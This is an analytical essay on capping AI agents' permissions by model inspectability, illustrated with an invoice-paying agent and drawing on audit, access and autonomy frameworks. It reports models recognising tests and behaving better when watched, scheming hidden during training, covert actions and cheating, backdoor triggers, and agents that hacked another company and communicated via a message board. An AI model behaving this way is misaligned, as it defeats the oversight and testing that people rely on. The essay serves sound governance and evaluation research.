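# Should an AI system's permissions be capped by how far its internals can be inspected?

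## What it means to inspect an AI system and to permit it to act

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out through tools such as email or a database, and taking in the result. Businesses already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and for each new task someone has to decide how much the agent may do without asking a person. Some people favour an inspection cap, a limit on a system's permissions that depends on how far people can inspect its internals. Under this rule, an agent would get more freedom only as people could see further into the model behind it, from its outputs to its logs, its weights and its internal computation.

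A company might use an AI agent to copy the amount, due date and bank account from supplier invoices into a spreadsheet that a clerk checks. The company now wants the agent to pay the invoices too. As is usual, an outside developer made the model, and the company accesses it over the internet. The clerk can correct a misread due date in a few minutes, but money sent to a fraudster's account may never be recovered. The company therefore has to decide what it needs to know about the model before giving the agent its bank credentials.

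Deciding what an AI system may do also requires knowing things that are not about the model. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people who grant permissions to agents care whether they can undo an action and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five other national cyber agencies, describes a case similar to the invoice one. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because everything happened under a trusted identity. The attack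 does not require a fault in the model, and a complete map of the model's internals would not have helped, because the mistake was to give the agent too much access.

### What there is to look at

A language model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters, which are set by training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input, so they change with the input while the weights stay the same. Gradients describe how a small change in each weight would raise or lower some measure of error. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, explain them as the updates that training makes to improve the model. Investigators can also calculate gradients with respect to the input and use them to search for inputs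 that make the model fail. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, often on a small set of new examples.

How much of this an investigator can examine depends on their access, which is usually described in terms from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define these terms for AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An investigator with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, usually through an API, the channel by which one program calls another. The invoice company already has this access. It could run ten thousand old invoices through the model, add some forged ones, and count the mistakes. Such tests can reveal failures, but Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that none remain.

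The company can also log what went into the agent, which tools it called and when. These logs may well be the most useful records for everyday supervision, but an entry showing that the agent called the payment tool at 14:02 doesn't show why it did so. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that traces in general make behaviour easier to follow without giving access to the internal state that produced it. Many models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. This text is another output of the model, and it may not match the computation that led to the payment, even if it reads like an explanation.

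Grey-box access adds some internal quantities to black-box access, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. The company might then notice that the model gave a 7 in an account number only slightly more probability than a 1. The term "grey-box access" has no settled meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, includes being able to see the chain of thought. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the term for a business that holds the logs, prompts and tool records of its own deployment but cannot see inside the model. A cap that based permissions on "grey-box access" would mean quite different things under these definitions.

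White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune it. Investigators with this access can search for failures much more effectively, and can check whether a little extra training brings back a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove. Developers worry that outsiders with this access might leak the model, so Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" version, in which outsiders run whatever analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

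Outside-the-box access is access to information about how a model was trained, tested and deployed, including the data, the documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. It is independent of the other kinds of access, because an auditor could have every training document and no weights, or the reverse. Proposals sometimes combine information and model access in a single scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), for example, uses three levels that run from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

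Outputs, logs and weights are successively deeper levels of inspection. Interpretability and secure hardware are not further levels, though popular accounts often list them that way. Interpretability is research that tries to explain what a model's internal computation represents and does, so it is something an investigator does with access. Casper and colleagues list it among the techniques that weights and activations make possible. They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. By querying the model, the auditor can only collect examples. With the activations, the auditor can try to train a classifier to identify the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier can do this, that is better evidence that the model will not pander in this way. The invoice company might want the same test for messages that claim to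 come from the chief executive. How well such methods work on large models is disputed.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps data secret and can prove which program it is running. It does this with an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software or model running on it. An auditor could study a model's weights inside such an environment without being able to copy them out, and the invoice company could check that the model it is using is the one the auditor studied. This check matters because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, a provider can update or retire a model without notice, and an investigator may then examine a different system from the one that did the harm. But a model that pays every forged invoice it receives could still have a valid attestation, because the attestation shows only which model is running,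 not whether it behaves well.

### What an agent may do

A permission is something a system may do without asking a person. The term covers the tools, data, money and other systems that it may use. Permissions are set largely outside the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that runs the loop and turns the model's text into actions, and it can include checkpoints where a person must approve. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools and services. Both are fairly ordinary software, which the business can often read and change even when it can't do the same with the model. An invoice agent with no payment tool and no bank credentials has no direct way to pay anyone, whatever its weights contain. Indirect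 ways are harder to rule out, since agents can combine permitted tools in sequences that nobody planned.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person's involvement. The two are easy to run together. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, separates autonomy from what it calls agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent has. A program that can use only a calculator, but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with dozens of tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The essay grades autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI system. Its five levels would look roughly like this for the invoice agent:

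| Level | Role of the user | What the user still does | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions | Summarises an invoice when the clerk asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Handles routine suppliers while the clerk handles disputes |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, but may be unable to take over | Draws up the week's payments and asks about priorities |
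| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Pays by itself, except above an agreed amount |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | Pays everything |

The essay's main claim is that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, separately from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow task. In the invoice case, an agent that reads every incoming email without human involvement may already be at level 5, and nobody minds, because it can only fill in a spreadsheet. When the company adds the payment tool, it can also lower the agent's autonomy by having the clerk approve each transfer, so that the agent has permission to propose payments but not yet to make them.

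*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents and found products across the whole range. Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5. Agents that businesses build on workflow platforms often ran at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, triggered by events such as a new email. Four of the browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. But requiring approval adds little safety if the user has stopped paying attention and one click lets the agent do something harmful. The essay itself includes a similar point about levels 4 and 5.

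The essay also proposes autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would give a third party (a government institute, a non-profit or a company) a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The third party would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or send the case back. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent got a new tool or environment, for example when the invoice agent got access to the bank.

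This ceiling on autonomy looks like an inspection cap because an outsider sets it, but the evidence behind it is behavioural, and the procedure does not require weights or activations. The suggested test also seems to measure capability, at least in part, although the essay aims to keep capability separate from autonomy. The tester starts with no user involvement, adds more until the agent reaches a chosen success rate, and then sets the autonomy level according to how much help the agent needed.

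### Access, understanding and assurance

Access is what someone may look at, understanding is what they can make of it, and assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. Talk of "seeing into" a model confuses the three, but someone can have one without another. If the developer sent the invoice company a copy of the weights, the company would have white-box access but would understand no more than before unless it employs specialists. A specialist might gain real understanding by finding the internal features that respond to urgent requests for money, but still be unable to say how often the agent will fall for a fake one. Without looking at the model at all, the company can be quite sure that the agent will not lose more than €500 a day if the bank enforces that limit on the account.

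*Frontier AI Auditing* defines assurance separately from access. The assurance an audit gives depends only "in part" on access, and also depends on the audit's scope and methods. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to grade it. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, similarly distinguishes evidence from assertion. A passing test is evidence about the behaviour the test exercised. A log is evidence that an event took place, but gives little evidence of whether the event was justified. A model's statement that a payment is low risk is only an assertion, however fluent. Dykstra adds that when one agent does the work, writes the tests and certifies the result, the evidence amounts to the agent vouching for itself.

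How much an inspection can establish also depends on who carries it out. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented incident at a financial advice firm, whose assistant runs on another company's model and has a tool that can execute transactions. Over some weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The firm has prompts, logs and tool records. It can establish that its policy checks ran as configured and that a suspicious document in the assistant's reference store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a conclusion of medium confidence. The regulator starts with reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It can show a pattern of harm but cannot tell whether the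 cause lay in the model or in its inputs, and by then the developer has updated the model.

So the developer tends to hold the evidence that best explains a failure and also has the most to lose from it, while the business that suffers the failure cannot get that evidence. Outside auditors are supposed to solve this problem. Their access depends on what the developer or the law gives them, and it can range from an ordinary API account to that of an embedded evaluator, who works inside the AI company with access close to an employee's. These parties also need different knowledge. In Dykstra's scheme, the person running an agent needs to know what it is doing now, whether it is still within its authority and how to stop it, while an auditor or regulator needs to know what claims the company makes, what supports them and who accepted the remaining uncertainty.

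### Two rules

The inspection cap can now take a more exact form:

permission ≤ f(access)

Here f is a function that assigns a ceiling to each degree of access and never lowers the ceiling as access grows. It sets only a maximum, so a company may always grant an agent less, however good the access. Permission is not a single number, and a working version of the rule would need an agreed ordering, since a read-only view of every contract and the right to spend €200 are hard to rank. It would also have to specify whose access counts. The rule does not seem to be an established proposal. It combines two separate lines of work, one on access for auditors and one on levels of autonomy. Casper and colleagues, for instance, argue for deeper access but do not make an agent's permissions depend on it.

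The rival rule replaces access with evidence:

permission ≤ g(evidence)

Evidence here means whatever supports a claim about how the agent will behave in its setting, or about how much harm it could do there. It includes findings from inside the model, tests, a record of past conduct, and external limits such as the bank's. The closest published statement is Dykstra's, that the scope of delegated authority should narrow "as evidence becomes thinner or assumptions become less certain". Dykstra adds that accountable people should set the bounds in advance, and that the agent should never set them while it runs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases and rolling them back after failures.

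The rules differ most clearly when an inspection finds a problem. Suppose auditors get white-box access to two models and discover a hidden backdoor in one. Because the access is the same, f gives both models the same ceiling, and the company needs another rule to keep the faulty one away from its bank account. Under g, the discovery lowers the faulty model's ceiling directly. An agent's record of handling payments without error for three years behind a closed API can also raise its ceiling under g, but not under f. Supporters of the cap reply that such a record may be worth little if a model can behave well because it is being observed. The cyber agencies' guidance warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations.

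The two rules would set similar limits on permissions if inspecting a model's internals were the only way to get good evidence about it. The more people can establish by other means, the more those limits differ. The invoice company, for example, will probably never see the model's weights. A strict cap would restrict its agent to reading invoices, unless an auditor's access counted on the company's behalf. The rival rule could let the agent start making small payments to familiar suppliers, with the clerk approving the rest.

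## Proposed scales of access and assurance, and how a cap would be built on them

An inspection cap needs a scale of access before it can assign permissions to each level. Bucknall and Trager published an early scheme in 2023 that sorts access into five kinds, after reviewing AI research papers and interviewing researchers about the access their work required. The first kind, sampling, means sending a model prompts and reading its answers, sometimes with the probabilities behind them. The next three are fine-tuning the model, inspecting its internals, and modifying those internals, for instance by overwriting an activation partway through a computation to see how the answer changes. The last kind, "meta" access, covers training data, snapshots of the model from earlier in its training, and related models of other sizes.

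These kinds of access have no single order. People who evaluated models mostly needed to sample from them, preferably after some fine-tuning, while people working on interpretability often needed both to inspect and to modify them. Bucknall and Trager wanted outside researchers to have the least access that would suffice for their work, so they had no reason to rank the kinds. A cap, however, needs a ranking, or at least a list of which combinations of access qualify a system for which permissions.

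### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes a scale of access for outside tests of abilities such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It distinguishes access to the model, information about the model and time, then combines them into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information, with examples | Time | Releases it might suit |
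|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including training snapshots, versions without safety training, and the chain of thought | System prompt, tools, safety measures, topics left out of the training data | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
| 2 | Adds fine-tuning, next-word probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Adds a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Models with a significant jump in capability |
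| 3 | Adds full activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator chooses | Adds the developer's full test reports and a breakdown of its training data | More than 20 business days | Models with a step change in capability, especially if the decision to deploy depends on the results |

Evaluators have often had much less time than the 20 business days (four weeks) required for level 1, a figure that comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the paper also gives the figure as one week). With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and they tend to find only the obvious problems.

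Level 2 was "clearly within reach" for the leading developers in January 2026, according to the same paper. Some of them had already offered parts of it, such as fine-tuning and next-word probabilities. Level 3 was more experimental. Researchers had used white-box methods on models whose weights anyone can download, but no outside evaluator had piloted them on a closed model.

Even level 3 may leave out important evidence, because an auditor with the finished weights and unlimited time might still be unable to reconstruct what happened during training. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from Apollo Research for outsiders to examine the training run. Apollo worries about scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. It expects signs of scheming to spike partway through training and then disappear from view before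 the final version, which is the one everybody tests. In the proposal's three tiers, evaluators would first test intermediate versions of the model, then study the training data and the model's attempts at its training tasks, and finally review how the developer responded to warning signs.

### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* apply to audits of AI developers. The cost figures below are loose estimates, and the readiness dates are forecasts made in early 2026. The dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

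| Level | Duration | Access to the developer's systems | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with the chain of thought and next-word scores | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
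| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Adds tamper-evident logs across the developer's infrastructure | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run private tests for dangerous capabilities, make a limited attempt to break the system's safeguards, and interview key staff about who is responsible for what. They take most of the company's statements at face value. They can catch abilities that show up under standard tests, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They will probably miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, and they can't detect intentional concealment. In the paper's suitably modest example of a conclusion, auditors who evaluated a system over an API for three weeks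 found no evidence that it could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

AAL-2 auditors read the company's documents but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, look for sandbagging (a model deliberately doing worse than it can), and ask staff in several departments how decisions really get made. They also check that the model they study is the one customers use. This should expose negligence and cherry-picked results. It won't expose problems in areas the auditors didn't sample. It also won't expose sophisticated fraud, because the auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. They would typically report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure for this deployment.

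At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system, process or decision. They review large training runs and releases as these happen, and do extensive interpretability research on the models. They can detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the records of computing use are good enough. For example, they might report that they can see all the major training runs and that the computing records show no hidden run above an agreed size. They could still miss tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that a very sceptical outsider would not rely on AAL-3 where the stakes are very high.

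AAL-4 is meant to convince that sceptic, using methods from the verification of arms control treaties. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, pay bounties to whistleblowers, and take samples of the hardware apart to look for tampering. They should be able to find even fairly small hidden training runs. They might conclude, for example, that hardware attestation and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed. The paper suggests that such audits might one day verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

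Auditors get white-box access to every model at AAL-3. AAL-4 adds little to what they can see inside a model, and nearly all its additions guard against a company that is trying to cheat. A cap based on how far people can inspect a model's internals would therefore reach its highest level before the assurance scale does. The two scales also place next-word scores differently, at AAL-1 on the assurance scale and level 2 on the access scale, so the same audit could give the invoice agent different permissions depending on which scale the cap used.

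### Levels reached by late 2026

Auditors have reached AAL-1. *Frontier AI Auditing* places some very recent assessments at that level, and Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares it to the outside evaluations AI companies were already using. Miles Brundage launched that institute, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), together with the framework.

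The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, and no published audit appears to carry that label or a higher one. Some assessments have met part of the standard. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation group METR assessed risks from the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. This goes well beyond testing one product over an API. METR has since listed another company-level assessment, on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026.

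An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is harder to place on these scales. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to MINT Research, they used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board the agents had used to communicate. Their access to the incident was unusually close, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and six days is far less than the months that AAL-2 requires.

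AVERI ran its own pilot in August 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, inside a trusted execution environment. The evaluators could not see the model's weights (Google DeepMind, 2026), and Google could not see their prompts. OpenMined, whose software coordinated both this test and a second one, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second test with its own private prompts.

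An evaluator who tests a model through its owner's API normally hands over the test questions, and the pilot addresses that problem. It doesn't let anyone see further into the model, though. The evaluators sent prompts and graded answers, which is black-box access with better confidentiality. The same equipment might later protect deeper inspection. For now, Andrew Trask of OpenMined and colleagues, who wrote the technical report on the pilot, know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to keep test questions secret, according to MINT Research. They put the added computing cost below 5% and found that most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

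*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and about the evaluators' independence. So the lower assurance levels may well become more common. But if a cap that took effect in December 2026 had reserved some permission for agents whose developers had passed an AAL-3 audit, probably no agent could have used it.

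### What the scales leave open

Neither scale sets what an AI system may do. The AALs measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, which can be unfavorable. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. If permissions simply rose with the AAL, that company would gain more freedom for its agents by letting auditors confirm that its safeguards were very poor.

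The access levels track the risk of a new release rather than that of a particular use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* mentions permissions only as something developers should tell evaluators about, along with the model's tools, so that evaluators can interpret their results. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, but otherwise leaves open which companies need which AAL. It also does not cover businesses that build products on other companies' models, such as the invoice company.

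Still, the step from these scales to a cap is fairly short. Let r(p) be the least access that someone must have had before an agent may hold permission p, and suppose that larger permissions never require less access. The requirement is then

access ≥ r(permission)

This is the inspection cap, permission ≤ f(access), stated in reverse. For any degree of access, f gives the largest permission whose requirement that access meets. A cap includes the familiar idea that riskier systems need deeper inspection first. It also ties that requirement to what a particular agent may do, and refuses the permission if nobody has carried out the inspection. Neither paper does this. Under a cap, poor access would stop the payment, whereas in both papers it weakens the evaluation.

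### A cap for the invoice agent

The table below is an illustration, and nobody has proposed these particular entries. It uses the three access levels, adds a row for an ordinary customer of the model, and assumes that the bank enforces the daily limit.

| Access to the model | Read invoices | Draft payments for the clerk to send | Pay up to €500 a day | Pay freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API account | Yes | No | No | No |
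| Level 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Level 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Level 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cells are debatable. If the clerk sends every payment, perhaps the top row should let the agent draft payments without four weeks of outside evaluation. But a clerk who gets 200 drafts a day may stop reading them, and then letting the agent draft payments is close to letting it pay. The company can find out whether this happens by watching the clerk, and an evaluator's access to the weights wouldn't help with that. The €500 limit is arbitrary too. Payments can be any amount, but the scale has only three steps, so nothing about level 2 explains why the agent may pay €500 and not €5,000.

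Suppose the company accepts the cells anyway. It still can't apply the table until it has made some further choices.

### When the forms of access differ

Actual access rarely fits one row. An auditor might get white-box access to the model for 25 business days but only minimal information about how the developer trained and tested it. That is level 3 for model access and time, but level 1 for information. The cap for the same audit then depends on how the scheme combines these levels. If the lowest level sets the cap, the invoice agent may only draft payments. If the average sets it, the score is about 2.3 and the agent may pay €500 a day. If the highest level sets it, the agent may pay freely.

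Of these, the weakest-form rule has the best support. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues that the forms of access do not appear to substitute for one another. For example, a backdoor is very hard to find by prompting the model, even for someone who has the full training dataset. Evaluators also need more time to use deeper access. In addition, a strongest-form rule would be easy to exploit, because a developer could get the highest permission by offering an ordinary API for an unlimited period.

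But according to the same paper, one form of access can partly make up for another. Next-word probabilities let evaluators reach statistically significant results from fewer samples, which makes up for some lost time. A strict weakest-form rule does not account for this, so it would place an auditor with 19 business days and complete access to everything else below level 1, behind one with 20 days and only the basic package.

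Another problem is that the access levels come from work on dangerous capabilities, so some of their requirements have little to do with handling invoices. At level 1, the developer tells evaluators which dual-use topics (those with both civilian and weapons uses) its training data covered. An evaluator would barely need that list to test whether the agent pays forged invoices, but if it were missing, the agent would not be allowed to draft payments. Bucknall and Trager found that the access researchers need varies greatly with what they are studying. This suggests defining the levels separately for each kind of harm, with one table for fraud and another for leaks of supplier data, which would be more sensible but take much more work.

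### Whose access counts

If the developer's own access counts, the cap restricts almost nothing. The developer has the weights, the training records and as much time as it wants, so every agent built on its models qualifies for level 3 from the start.

Counting only the access of the business that uses the agent has the opposite effect. Nearly every company that rents a closed model would remain in the top row of the table. A company that downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, would get white-box model access immediately. It might still fail on information, since publishing weights doesn't oblige a developer to publish its training data or internal tests. Outsiders can at least study such models without the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without the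 companies' involvement.

For closed models, the only workable option is probably to let an outside auditor's access count for every customer. The invoice company could hardly spend $1 million on an AAL-2 audit to find out whether its agent may pay suppliers. If a developer with ten thousand business customers commissioned one audit, it would cost $100 per customer.

That audit would cover the developer's systems but not the software the invoice company has built around the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a model which refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still enable harm once other software chains its actions together. The company can inspect its own software, so a cap might combine the auditor's access to the model with the company's access to the rest. The weakest-form question would then apply to these two kinds of access as well.

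Customers also need to learn something from the audit. After the Gemini pilot, AVERI sent its findings to Google in confidence and published no safety score. A cap based purely on access would not need a score, but a customer's finance director would probably want at least a published conclusion. The company's decision would then rest on evidence as well as access.

### When the model changes

An inspection applies to the version inspected. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a certificate specify the model version, safety settings and deployment route it covers, and that its level drop automatically after a material change. Nobody has settled what counts as material. A new tool, a looser filter or a decision to route some users to a different model can alter the risk without changing the weights.

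The strictest rule would suspend the permission at every update until someone repeated the inspection. If the developer updated the model every six weeks and each inspection took 20 business days, the invoice agent would be unable to make payments for four weeks out of every six. Inspecting each update before release would avoid these interruptions, but a model may change a lot in its last weeks before release, so evaluators could end up studying a version too different from the one customers get. Alternatively, the company could stay on the inspected version if the developer kept it available. Bucknall and Trager asked for such continued availability so that researchers could finish their work on one model after a newer one came out. A company that kept the older version would miss any security fixes in the newer one.

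A looser rule would let the agent keep its permission after a minor update if the new version passed a level 1 evaluation, the level the access scale suggests for such updates. Somebody would then have to decide which updates are minor, and further training can change behaviour considerably. MINT Research describes an Apollo experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. In a scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. The run included no safety training, and Apollo had fine-tuned the versions for the experiment, so the figures don't describe a normal product update. They still give some reason not to let the developer alone decide which updates are minor.

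Any lapse rule also depends on someone noticing the update. AAL-2 auditors check that the model they examined is the one in use, but AAL-1 auditors rely heavily on what the audited company tells them. An invoice company that depended on an AAL-1 audit might learn of a change only from the developer's announcement, or from a hardware attestation if the developer offered one. It could then keep the agent running but move it one column to the left in the table, from paying €500 a day to drafting payments for the clerk to send, until an auditor had examined the new version.

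## The case for capping permissions by inspectability

A company whose agent has passed every test may reasonably ask why it should wait for auditors to examine the model before letting the agent pay suppliers. The best answer has several steps and draws on arguments made by people who want deeper access to AI models for other reasons. Much of it holds even if no one can yet interpret what they find inside a model.

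| Step | Does it depend on interpretability? |
|---|---|
| Tests only sample what a system does | No |
| Rare or concealed faults can escape the sample | No |
| Wider permissions raise the cost of a fault that escapes | No |
| So wider permissions need evidence of another kind | No |
| That evidence lies inside the model | Partly. Better searches for faults work now, but ruling faults out needs better tools |
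| A cap would lead developers to make models easier to inspect | Yes, on its improving in response |

### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose the company tests its agent on 10,000 invoices and the agent handles every one correctly. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. For n clean tests, the upper bound is roughly

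p ≤ 3/n

With this record, an agent that takes a million actions a day could still fail up to 300 times a day, though the true number may well be zero. To lower that upper bound to one failure a day, the testers would need three million clean tests.

If the invoice company handles 200 invoices a day, or 50,000 in a working year, the same record allows for 15 failures a year. If the agent only fills in a spreadsheet, those failures might take the clerk an hour or two to fix. If the agent pays freely and the average invoice is €8,000, they could cost €120,000, even though the evidence about the agent is the same.

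Permissions can also make a harmful outcome more likely. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study dangerous tasks with several stages, where testers start the agent at each stage separately because it so rarely completes the whole task. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. The testers want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. Permission to save files between sessions could plausibly let an agent keep more of its progress.

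So far, though, this is an argument for more testing. If a program can generate invoices and check the answers for one cent per test, three million tests cost €30,000, much less than the higher levels of audit. The case for inspection depends on there being faults that more tests of the same kind would miss.

### Faults that more tests would miss

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes the case where a model fails only in response to a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use. For example, a carmaker might test a self-driving car mostly on clear roads and then sell it to someone who lives in a snowy region. The tests could miss a fault that appears only in snow, even though neither the car nor its maker deceived anyone.

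In the invoice case, the trigger might be a phrase that makes the agent accept a changed bank account. Suppose the phrase appears in one test invoice in 100,000 but in 5% of real ones, because fraudsters have learned that it works. Then there is about a 90% chance that none of 10,000 test invoices would contain it. The company would see no failures and calculate a failure rate of at most 0.03%, while the agent mishandled ten payments a day.

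No cleverer analysis of the same test results would solve this. Let ε be how often the trigger appears in tests, δ how often it appears in use, m the number of tests, and L the extra loss when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, any estimate of the risk in use will be wrong on average by at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

With the figures above and L = 1, the error is at least 1.1 percentage points, more than 35 times the company's supposed upper bound. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, Srivastava also shows, someone could build a trigger that no tester without the secret key could find in any practical amount of time.

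These are worst-case results and don't show how common such faults are. A company worried about changed bank accounts can also write more tests for them, but that doesn't help with faults nobody has thought of, or with a model that misbehaves only when it isn't being tested.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Suppose a model recognises a fraction q of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, while in the rest it behaves as it would in real use. Only the unrecognised tests then count as evidence, and the bound becomes

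p ≤ 3 / (n(1 − q))

If q is 99%, the 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100 would. The bound rises from 0.03% to 3%, or up to 30,000 failures a day for the agent that takes a million actions. If the model recognises every test, the tests provide no bound. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the assumption that success rates are no higher in deployment than in tests, and note that the audit itself does not test it.

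Models recognise some tests, and what they write is a poor guide to how many. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate at which the models mentioned being evaluated without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who read only their reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

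Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes what it does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing remarks about being evaluated raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong contributor peralice, reports a stronger effect in a newer model, based on a quick and admittedly tentative experiment. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%).

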